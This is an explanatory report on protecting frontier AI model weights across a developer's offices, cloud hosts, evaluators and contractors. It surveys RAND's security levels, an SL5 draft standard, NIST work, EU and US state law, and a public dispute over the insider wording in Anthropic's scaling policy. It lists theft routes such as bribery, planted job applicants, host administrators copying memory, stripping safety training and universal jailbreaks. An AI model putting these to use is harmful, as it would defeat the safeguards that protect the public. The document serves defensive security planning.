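# Keeping AI model weights equally secure across a developer's offices, cloud partners and contractors

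## What are model weights, and who outside head office can reach them?

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot has two parts, its architecture and its weights. The architecture is a fairly short description, in code, of how the model's calculations fit together. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations (the term usually also covers numbers called "biases"), and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. They start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the vast amount of text it is trained on. The weights can't be worked out from the architecture, so the only ways to get them are to train the model or copy the file.

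Many of the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models of their time, sell the use of a model while keeping its weights secret. Customers send requests to a data centre, where the model runs and returns an answer. Because these requests pass through systems that the developer controls or has agreed with a partner, the developer or its partner can refuse a request, close an account or look for misuse. Anyone with a copy of the weights can avoid these controls. The developer therefore has to guard the weights in its own offices in several countries, in data centres that belong to other companies, and against misuse of the accounts that contractors hold on its systems. It may not be able to guard them equally well in every case.

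In its study of how to secure the weights of frontier models, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put their size at terabytes. A trillion parameters at two bytes each, for example, take up two terabytes. Copying that much data takes about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection and under half an hour over a ten-gigabit one, and the copy fits on a portable drive. RAND considers the size a help to defenders because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block. It helps more at the edge of an office network than inside a data centre, where models are routinely loaded onto new machines.

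A thief who has the weights file needs only two more things, which are computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and thought a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Developers spend far more. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

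The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. The original stays where it was, so the theft may go unnoticed. The copy runs without contacting the developer, so closing an account or changing a password won't disable it, and the thief can make further copies at no cost. The thief can also remove the safety training. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, ranks this above the loss of the intellectual property. RAND knew of one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and on a model from the French developer Mistral in early 2024.

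### Four losses that go by one name

News reports speak of a "stolen" or "breached" model for at least four different events, and the defences against them have little in common.

*Theft of the weights* is the one just described.

*Unauthorised use* means somebody reaches the running model through its normal interface without permission, for example with a contractor's login. The intruder can query the model but can't take a copy of its weights. The access ends once the developer finds and closes the account. Outsiders gained this kind of access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

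*Loss of training methods* means that outsiders learn the architecture, the techniques that make a training run cheaper, or the recipe for the data. Thiergart calls these methods much harder to secure than the weights, because such a secret can be a couple of lines of code. RAND makes a similar point about the architecture, which an engineer can memorize and which many more people need to know. File size offers no protection here, but a rival who learns the methods still has to pay for the training run.

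*Imitation*, or distillation, doesn't require access to the weights. The imitator asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model has its own weights and only resembles the original. RAND's study covers "mimicry" of the weights alongside theft and copying, which makes sense if the concern is who ends up with the capability. This grouping is less useful for planning security at a data centre, because locked cages and vetted technicians don't stop a paying customer from collecting answers to train another model.

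Protecting weights equally across sites is mainly about preventing their theft. The other losses matter here when they help someone steal the weights, such as when a contractor's login gives access to more than the chat window or a leaked document describes where the files are.

### From training run to customer

Anthropic is a convenient example because it had to describe its business to investors before it went public in November 2026. Between the first day of training and the first sale, many groups of people have some degree of access to one of its models. The table shows the most access that each group's work ordinarily requires.

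| Who | When | Closest ordinary approach |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers at head office | Training onward | The weights, for some; the running model, for most |
| Engineers in foreign research offices | Training and launch | The same as head-office colleagues in the same job |
| Staff in sales offices | Sale | The running model |
| Hosts (companies whose data centres run the model) | Training and sale | The weights, unless encryption keeps the host out |
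| Customers' own data centres, where a developer allows this | Sale | The weights, on the customer's premises |
| Outside evaluators | Before and after release | The running model and confidential information |
| Data-labelling firms | Later stages of training | The running model's answers; hints about methods |
| Vendors of software and support | Throughout | Usually information; the weights, if their tools run on the machines that hold them |

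During training, the software saves the weights at intervals so that a hardware fault does not wipe out weeks of work. A file worth stealing therefore exists well before launch. Some of the people who keep the run going work outside California. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* is for someone to "own critical aspects of our production pretraining pipeline", debug everything from hardware errors to training dynamics, and be on call during launches. The job requires five days a week in the London office. Another Anthropic advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training*, is for a Zurich team that works on the next generation of models.

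Neither job requires the ability to download the weights. RAND observes that most uses of the weights do not require free read access to the whole file, so a developer can put a restricted interface between engineers and the weights. But Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected the industry to move them back into data centres. Weights on a laptop need protection wherever the laptop is, in London or anywhere else.

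Anthropic is adding offices and now has eleven outside the United States. Its head office is in San Francisco, according to its share-offering prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and it had more than 1,300 employees in the Bay Area in January (SFist, 2026). When it announced its Milan office in May, Anthropic (2026) counted six in Europe, including London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich and Munich. In the Asia-Pacific region, Anthropic named Tokyo, Bengaluru, Seoul and Sydney, and *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reported that the region's fifth office opened in Singapore on 14 October. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, more than 50 staff were working from WeWork shared offices when the company leased its own space there, Banker & Tradesman reported.

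Counting offices exaggerates the exposure, though. The Milan team is there to work with Italian companies and software developers, and its salespeople can use Claude without access to the file it runs from. London is different. CDO Magazine (2026) reported in April that the office had more than 200 staff and plans for space for 800, and an Anthropic manager called the city one of the company's most important research and commercial hubs outside the US. Even a sales office is a way into the company, however, because an impostor in a minor post has a staff account and colleagues to deceive. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that people seeking jobs "under false identities" have targeted it and that it expects more of them.

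Hosts are the outsiders with the closest access to the weights. A chip can calculate only with numbers in its memory, so any data centre that runs Claude has to hold the weights in some form. Whoever controls the machine could therefore get at them fairly easily, though encryption that stays on while the chip works can make this harder. Forlini's account of the prospectus names three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, together with SpaceX, from which Anthropic has arranged up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, drew on an earlier draft of the prospectus and listed two more cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

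Anthropic also has software that assigns work to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. It built the software to save money and to depend less on any one supplier. Spreading work this way probably means that the same model has to be stored in several places with different owners, in forms prepared for different hardware.

As well as hosting the weights, Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, have invested in it and buy its models. The prospectus warns that they may "gain insight" into how the business runs and what computing it needs. As Forlini reports it, the warning concerns commercial knowledge rather than copied weights, but either would involve the same people and machines.

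Anthropic's plan to reduce this dependence, called Anthropic Direct, may remove competitors from the arrangement, but other companies' technicians will remain. Forlini describes the plan as setting up the company's own data centres, but partners will find the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing for $125.2 billion over five years.

Some developers may install a model in a customer's own data centre, which banks and governments like because their data never leaves the premises. The customer then holds the weights, and the developer controls neither the building nor the staff. To protect the weights, it relies on contract terms and any protections built into the hardware.

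Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, used to have much less access. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), a nonprofit, had ten business days of access to the running model through the programming interface, with the model's reasoning visible, plus benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. In October, the company began to give a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members work with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

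Outsiders with access like an employee's can see information that a rival would want, even if they can't reach the weights, which most employees have no reason to read. METR's evaluators saw evidence that Anthropic later redacted from the public version of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, so METR's six are not the only outsiders to account for.

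Data-labelling firms supply workers who write model answers and grade the model's outputs. These workers have to see what the model produces, sometimes before its release, and their tasks reveal some of what the developer is trying to teach it. They don't need access to the weights. Most software and support vendors hold only information such as staff lists, support tickets and logs. But if a vendor's monitoring tool runs with full privileges on the machine where the weights are in memory, the vendor may have as much access as the developer's own administrators, however the contract describes the service.

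### What "uniform" could mean

A developer that wants the same protection everywhere will set a baseline, the minimum that every place, person and company able to reach the weights must meet. "The same" can mean three things, which lead to different results when applied to the groups above. For example, a rule might require two people to approve any copying of the weights.

*Identical controls* means that this rule, and every other, applies in the same form at every site. Such a standard is easy to write and fairly easy to check, but the rule's effect depends on the site. In the London office, it stops an engineer from acting alone. At a host, it can be in force and make no difference, because an administrator who controls the machine may be able to copy its memory without touching the developer's approval system. Identical controls would be wasteful at other sites, because a sales office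 with no route to the weights does not need a data centre's guards. Developers vary controls even within one campus. Constantin, relaying the *Financial Times*, describes a building at Meta's headquarters site that only its Superintelligence Lab's staff may freely enter, and "tented spaces" that close off parts of OpenAI's offices.

*Equal strength* means that every place with access to the weights could keep out the same attacker, such as a criminal gang or a state intelligence service, even if the controls differ. RAND's five security levels follow this logic. The two-person rule might be enough in London, while the host would need encryption that its own administrators cannot undo. This sense matters most for theft, since a thief needs only one copy and will look for the easiest place to get it. It is also the hardest to establish, because an auditor can see whether a rule is in force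 but has to estimate whether a site would hold against an intelligence service.

*Common rules with recorded exceptions* is more modest. One written policy covers everyone, and a site that cannot comply records which rule it breaks, why, what it does instead, who approved the exception and when that approval ends. The record would list the host's administrators as exempt from the two-person rule. The procedure is the same everywhere, but protection still varies with the exceptions. The developer knows where protection is weak, provided that somebody reads the record and has the authority to refuse an exception.

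## What do published standards and laws require of offices, hosts and suppliers?

Much of the discussion of weight security uses terms from a 2024 RAND study based on interviews with more than 30 people from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND ranks attackers in five classes and matches each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. It offers the levels as non-binding benchmarks for security teams to adapt, rather than as a standard that a company can pass or fail.

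### Who might steal the weights, and how

RAND lists 38 routes to the weights in nine categories. Fifteen are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the system that controls access, or bypassing it. Five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Three involve listening in, picking up stray signals from equipment, or getting into a network with no outside connection. Seven are physical and range from planting a small device to a military takeover. Three run through suppliers, and five target people through means such as bribery and extortion.

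The experts estimated how likely each route was to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Finding an additional, less secure copy of the data scored 3 for criminal gangs and insiders, and 5 for a leading state's hackers. For the gangs and insiders, bribery scored 4 and placing a spy among job candidates scored 1. For a leading state, placing a spy scored 3 in a routine operation and 5 in a top-priority one.

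These scores are rough averages, and opinions varied much more on bribery, break-ins and suppliers than on hacking. Even so, the score for spare copies is a concern for a company with many sites, because extra spending at head office does not protect a less secure copy elsewhere.

| Attacker class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
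| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money but real access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state, routine operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 |
| OC5 | Leading state, top priority | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus methods years ahead of public knowledge | SL5 |

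RAND makes weaker claims for its higher security levels. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3.

### What the levels mean for many sites

Each level includes everything below it. The table gives the measures that matter most to a company with several offices, hosts and suppliers.

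| Level | Copies of the weights | People with access | Suppliers | Sites | Staff screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly on a standard cloud provider's machines | Relevant groups of employees | A check on the reputation of important software | The cloud provider's guards | None, only basic training |
| SL2 | On servers, never on laptops; the rules cover every copy | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | A security review of every new supplier | Guarded data centres; cameras, alarms and guards at offices | None, but regular training and mock phishing |
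| SL3 | In a few centrally managed locations | At most 100 through an interface that limits output, 50 directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies | No outside service reaches the weights; suppliers near other sensitive material match the developer's security | Two locked doors or checkpoints; frequent sweeps for intruders and devices | Background checks for all; extensive screening every six months for people near the weights |
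| SL4 | In isolated installations with hardware limits on output | No one person or pair can enter without further approval | No third party ever reaches the weights | At least a separate room; no phones or laptops nearby | A programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, or in tamper-proof devices that cannot output the weights | Nobody works alone, even with authorisation | In-house software, or software from an extremely reliable source | Armed guards, and protection equal to that for top-secret material | As at SL4, plus physical protection for key people |

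Nearly all the measures up to SL2 can be applied at any site. A foreign office or a host can issue hardware security keys, encrypt its disks and install security updates within 7 days on staff devices and 21 days on production systems. RAND accepts a standard cloud provider's data centre as physically secure enough for this level. Many of SL3's software measures can be applied anywhere too. Two people in different countries can approve a change to sensitive code, and an engineer in London can fine-tune a model through a restricted interface without reading the weights file.

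But SL2's threat model excludes insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could meet SL2 at every site and still be equally vulnerable at each one to a contractor who takes a bribe.

From SL3 upward, the measures are hard to apply to hosts. At SL3, RAND bars every third-party service from the weights but also lets a developer keep them in the cloud, provided that the network is for sensitive data only and no other customer shares the machines. It doesn't explain how a cloud company can run those machines without counting as a third party with access. RAND also wants the developer or a high-end security firm to handle physical security, not the building's owner, but at a host's data centre the owner usually handles it. Accepting the host's guards would therefore be an exception to the rule, even if they are excellent.

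The limits on how many people can copy the weights raise a similar problem. A maximum of 20 makes sense for one company with one staff list. But if a developer uses several hosts, and each has a handful of administrators who could copy a machine's memory, those administrators alone might exceed the maximum. The experts also disagreed about these limits. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, and others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

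At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, also have to approve each full copy of the weights, such as one made for a new data centre. This is manageable for a few large sites, but it would be a burden for a developer that moves its models between hosts whenever computing becomes cheaper somewhere else.

For SL4, RAND suggests capping everything that leaves an isolated installation at about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year (100 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model), so that a thief would need decades to get the whole file out. But RAND allows several installations, each with its own copy. If ten installations each had this allowance, a thief inside all ten could take a different part of the weights from each and have half the model within a year. To prevent this, the developer would need one allowance for the whole company, divided among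 its sites.

The same cap applies to the model's answers to customers. At about four bytes per token, 100 gigabytes is 25 billion tokens, or 25,000 a year for each of a million users. This is small for a commercial service, which may be why the experts disagreed about whether such limits were practical. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet SL4, though a more specialised one might.

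RAND calls for an elite external team to test the defences at SL3, using employee credentials and access to the system's design and code. Such a team holds much of what a thief would need, so its laptops and offices should also meet the baseline.

Finally, several of the measures at higher security levels are based on American services or programmes. RAND gives Amazon's cloud service for the US government as an example of a suitable cloud at SL3, and US government programmes as models for staff screening at SL4. An office outside the US can copy the procedures, but it may not be able to get the same information about its staff or the same help from an intelligence service.

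### Protecting methods as well as weights

RAND researchers have since extended the framework to training methods. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe 44 routes by which outsiders could learn a developer's techniques, and define five "insight security levels" to match the five attacker classes. These levels supplement the original ones, and a developer may aim for a different level on each scale, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

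An obvious way to reduce the work of securing weights is to keep them out of most offices. This protects methods much less, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find those in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The experts in their study rated approaching people and exploiting weaknesses in staff procedures as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers, whereas the 2024 study gave amateurs the lowest score for bribery. These ratings are compatible because careless talk at a conference can reveal a method but not the weights.

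The main remedy is to divide knowledge so that each person and system holds only part of it. The first two levels are close to good industry practice. At levels 4 and 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect shielded facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A research office abroad with no access to the weights would therefore still need strong protection if its staff knew how the next model worked.

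### A standard for the highest level

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its members include security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adds requirements to the main US government catalogue of security controls, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

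The draft addresses the distance between sites by separating the weights from most of the people who work on them. Offices and data centres can share one network, with encrypted links between sites and no connection to outside networks. The weights are kept in "weight enclaves" within that network, each inside a single facility. A company may have several enclaves, but any transfer above a set bandwidth must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. They suggest carrying updates between sites once a day, but call the idea speculative.

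An office on this network has to meet every requirement that a data centre does, so the controls are identical at every site. The office's engineers would work in a sealed room with interlocking doors, no wireless devices and, unless safety codes require them, no windows. The alternative is to move the engineers to the data centres, but Thiergart said in 2025 that none of them wanted to live in the desert.

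The draft sorts staff into five tiers by how close their work brings them to the weights. Only the top tier may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Vendors need an escort from the top tier, who logs everything the vendors do. A host's technicians would therefore have to pass the developer's strictest vetting or work under constant supervision. The draft requires the top tier to be rescreened only every 13 months, while RAND suggested every six months at SL3. Intensive monitoring between screenings is meant to make up for the longer interval.

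For suppliers, Thiergart and colleagues rely on flow-down clauses, contract terms that require a supplier to meet a security rule and to impose it on its own suppliers. They want the developer to look as far as "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers", companies it has no contract with and may not know about.

The draft's largest gap for a company with hosts is that its sealed network cannot run models that answer customers over the internet, which are the copies that hosts mostly hold. The network is for developing and training models and for using them inside the company. Thiergart and colleagues start with internal use because they expect a frontier model's value to come increasingly from the developer's own research. Even if they are right, the network doesn't help secure the models that developers are selling now.

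They are also unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the best state attackers, even with several encryption devices in a row. Both questions matter a good deal for distant sites. Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site manager accredits each facility, so two companies could judge similar buildings differently.

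In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher of the 2024 study, wrote that no site could then both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states. He proposed small pilot sites that would run models but not train them, followed by government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Under this plan, a few special sites would have the highest level of protection, and a developer's ordinary offices and hosts would have less.

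### Standards for the host's machines

NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers the computers, storage and networks that run AI models. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative, although most differences between hosts are in those areas. The guidance is voluntary, but the law-firm briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* suggests that it may be incorporated into government purchasing rules and commercial contracts, as earlier NIST publications were. NIST is also writing sets of controls that cover model weights directly, in a project it recently renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems.

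The European standards body ETSI has published security requirements for platforms that host AI models, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. These could be useful to a developer because they apply to the platform, whoever owns the model on it.

General data-centre standards are less useful against state attackers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified work, they rarely call for enough protection against stray electromagnetic signals. A host can therefore meet every standard its other customers care about and still fall short of SL4 or SL5.

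### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company may show compliance by other means.

Under Commitment 6 of the Safety and Security chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories promise "adequate cybersecurity protection for models and physical infrastructure along the entire lifecycle" (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025). Each developer states which attackers it intends to keep out. The list must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, which puts the minimum close to SL3. It includes state attackers only if the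 developer expects them.

The Code binds the developer that signs it and gives a host no duties of its own, unless the host also offers such models. But an appendix affects the host's premises indirectly by requiring the developer to keep a register of every device and location that stores its unreleased weights, restrict physical access to data centres, and run background checks on employees and contractors who could access the weights. The developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. None of the other legal rules comes as close to requiring equally strong security at every site.

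The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and the register has no exception for data centres outside Europe. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Inspecting a server room in another country would be much harder than fining the developer that uses it.

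### California and New York

California took a lighter approach. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The company must update the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

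The phrase "internal or external parties" covers everyone, so a host's technician is included whether or not they count as an insider. But it doesn't specify how strong an attacker the developer must withstand, and the law sets no separate rules for hosts, contractors or foreign sites. The developer decides how to deal with them and describes its practices in a framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. The public may not learn much from the framework, since developers can redact passages to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

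The law also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer might therefore not have to report that a spy had copied a model from a host's data centre.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have required reasonable cybersecurity protections and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The bill named "sophisticated actors" among the attackers. It covered models within the developer's control, so it was arguable whether it covered a copy on a customer's own premises. It applied to models that companies developed, deployed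 or ran at least partly in New York, so a server's location alone would not have determined whether the bill applied.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish their safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

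In all three places, the law makes the developer responsible for protecting the weights. A host or a data-labelling firm has to protect them only if a contract requires it to, or if it develops frontier models itself, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do. A regulator who finds weak security at a host can act against the developer. The developer then has to persuade the host, which may be its supplier, investor and competitor, to fix the problem.

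| Standard or law | Offices | Hosts | Suppliers | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels (voluntary) | Same measures wherever staff can reach the weights | Standard cloud at SL2, dedicated machines at SL3, perhaps a specialised service at SL4 | Security review at SL2, security equal to the developer's at SL3 | No access to weights from SL3, but security testers get code and staff credentials |
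| SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues (voluntary) | Every requirement, at every office on the network | Each enclave in one facility; strict vetting or an escort for technicians | Flow-down clauses through every tier | An escort in secure rooms |
| NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (voluntary) | Outside its scope | Computers, storage and networks, but not buildings or staff | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
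| EU Code of Practice (one way to meet a binding duty) | In the register if they store weights | In the register, but with no duties of their own | Background checks for contractors who could reach the weights | The same checks, if they are contractors who could reach the weights |
| California's SB 53 (binding) | Whatever the developer's framework promises | No separate rule | No separate rule | The framework describes how the developer uses them |
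| New York's RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | Whatever the developer's published practices promise | No separate duty to protect another company's weights | No separate duty to protect the weights | No separate duty to protect the weights |

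## Do developers' own commitments cover their partners, and are they met?

The law leaves the security of hosts and contractors to the developer, so much depends on what the developer has voluntarily promised. The large developers publish safety policies that include a promise to secure model weights, and how far it extends to hosts and contractors depends on the wording.

Some developers name the attackers they intend to stop. xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) describes security strong enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing the company's critical model information. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. Commitments like these cover hosts and contractors without mentioning them, because a developer breaks its commitment if the attacker steals the weights from anywhere.

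Some developers describe security measures in their commitments. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) listed security controls for its more dangerous models, along with regular checks by outside auditors. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) called for tight limits on who could access the weights of high-risk models, and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) described protections built into its cloud servers. Each measure protects weights only where someone applies it, so readers need to check whether it works at a cloud host or a contractor. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves room for weaker protection where the full measures would cost too much.

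Developers revise these policies often (Anthropic has issued five versions of its own in 2026), so the other six may have changed since.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon run their own models largely in their own data centres, so they have less need for outside hosts. But their policies cover the models they develop themselves. Protection for the copies of Claude on their machines depends on Anthropic's contracts and the cloud's general security. The same goes for SpaceX, which owns xAI and rents chips to Anthropic.

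### Anthropic's promise against corporate spies

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, mentioned partners, and the wording led to a long public argument. It took effect on 14 May 2025 and set out the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

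The policy covered attacks by hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. If a model ran in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might differ, Anthropic had to document how it would still meet the standard.

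Version 2.2 also put "sophisticated insiders" out of scope. Anthropic defined them as insiders who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard did cover other insiders, whom it classed as a "basic" risk.

A cloud host's staff could be in or out of scope. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have reason to want a rival's model, so a team that one of them sent to copy Claude would look like corporate espionage, which was in scope. But their staff have access to the systems that process the weights. If they count as insiders, they are sophisticated insiders, who were out of scope.

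### Who counts as an insider

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably not keeping its promise. Anthropic offered Claude in many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions and had just announced that it would do so through Microsoft, so he reasoned that the weights had to be in many ordinary data centres. A senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to take them, and the team could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to its own machine. Habryka thought that a competent team with unlimited physical access to a machine could then extract the weights without much difficulty. As evidence, he cited Anthropic's own paper on how to prevent this, since most of the measures it describes were not yet standard practice in data centres.

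He thought such a theft unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50 percent, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. One critic thought even this far too high, since the theft would be a crime and could permanently damage the company. But Anthropic had promised to withstand a class of attackers, with no exception for those unlikely to try.

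Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, without exception. He could not discuss particular partnerships. By his account, the same standard applies at a cloud host, but he did not say whether it covers theft by the host itself. According to Habryka, Clinton later added briefly that the standard's exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

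Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued that the threat was out of scope. He used "insider" roughly as the US cybersecurity agency CISA does, to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

Habryka estimated that under this reading, some 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders. He and the people he had asked had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy's definition covered access to the *systems* that process the weights, which is much more common than permission to access the weights themselves.

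Karnofsky then accepted that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and said he didn't know why the policy was worded as it was. This changed his position considerably, because it meant that a technician who can touch the machine but has no permission to access the weights was in scope after all. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he didn't know every detail of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

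The argument therefore produced three definitions, with different consequences for the promise.

| Who is a sophisticated insider | A host's executive or technician | What Anthropic has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to systems that process the weights (Habryka) | An outsider, and in scope | Stop the host itself from taking the weights |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to those systems | An insider, and out of scope | Nothing about theft by these people |
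| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's clarification) | In scope, unless authorised | Stop everyone at the host except the authorised few |

The middle definition is the only one under which Anthropic keeps its promise no matter how weak a host's defences are against its own staff. But that definition fits badly with Anthropic's explanation for the exclusion. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic partly justifies the exclusion by citing "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". That reason doesn't apply to a few thousand people at other companies, because they aren't Anthropic's employees and a few thousand isn't a small number.

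The rest of Anthropic's explanation supports Karnofsky on a different point. Anthropic mainly worried that large numbers of people would be able to use an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. A cloud company that stole Claude to improve its own models would have a strong incentive to keep the copy to itself. That is a sensible reason to leave cloud companies out of the promise, but Anthropic should have written the exception into the policy.

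Under the other two definitions, Anthropic kept its promise only if a host's staff could not get the weights out of a running machine. Another participant thought this was impossible, because Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot access customers' data. Habryka thought that physical access could defeat such designs. Clinton gave no details that would settle the disagreement.

### What later versions changed

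Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, contains neither the list of attackers nor the clause about partners' environments.

Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include security controls. It may change the controls as long as the protection is at least equally robust. For future models, it no longer lists required controls in advance because it found such lists "overly rigid". It prefers to ask what argument about risk a developer should be able to make, and which attackers that argument should address.

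This doesn't settle the dispute about hosts, because a promise to keep protection at least as strong as before is unclear wherever the record of the earlier protection is unclear. The new version requires Anthropic to protect against a host's executives only if ASL-3 already covered them in 2025.

Anthropic's closest thing to a rule about partners is now a contract review. Its Responsible Scaling Officer checks that major contracts, such as those for deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy. This could work well for a host, since Anthropic has the most influence before it signs. But outsiders can't see the contract or learn what the officer asked for.

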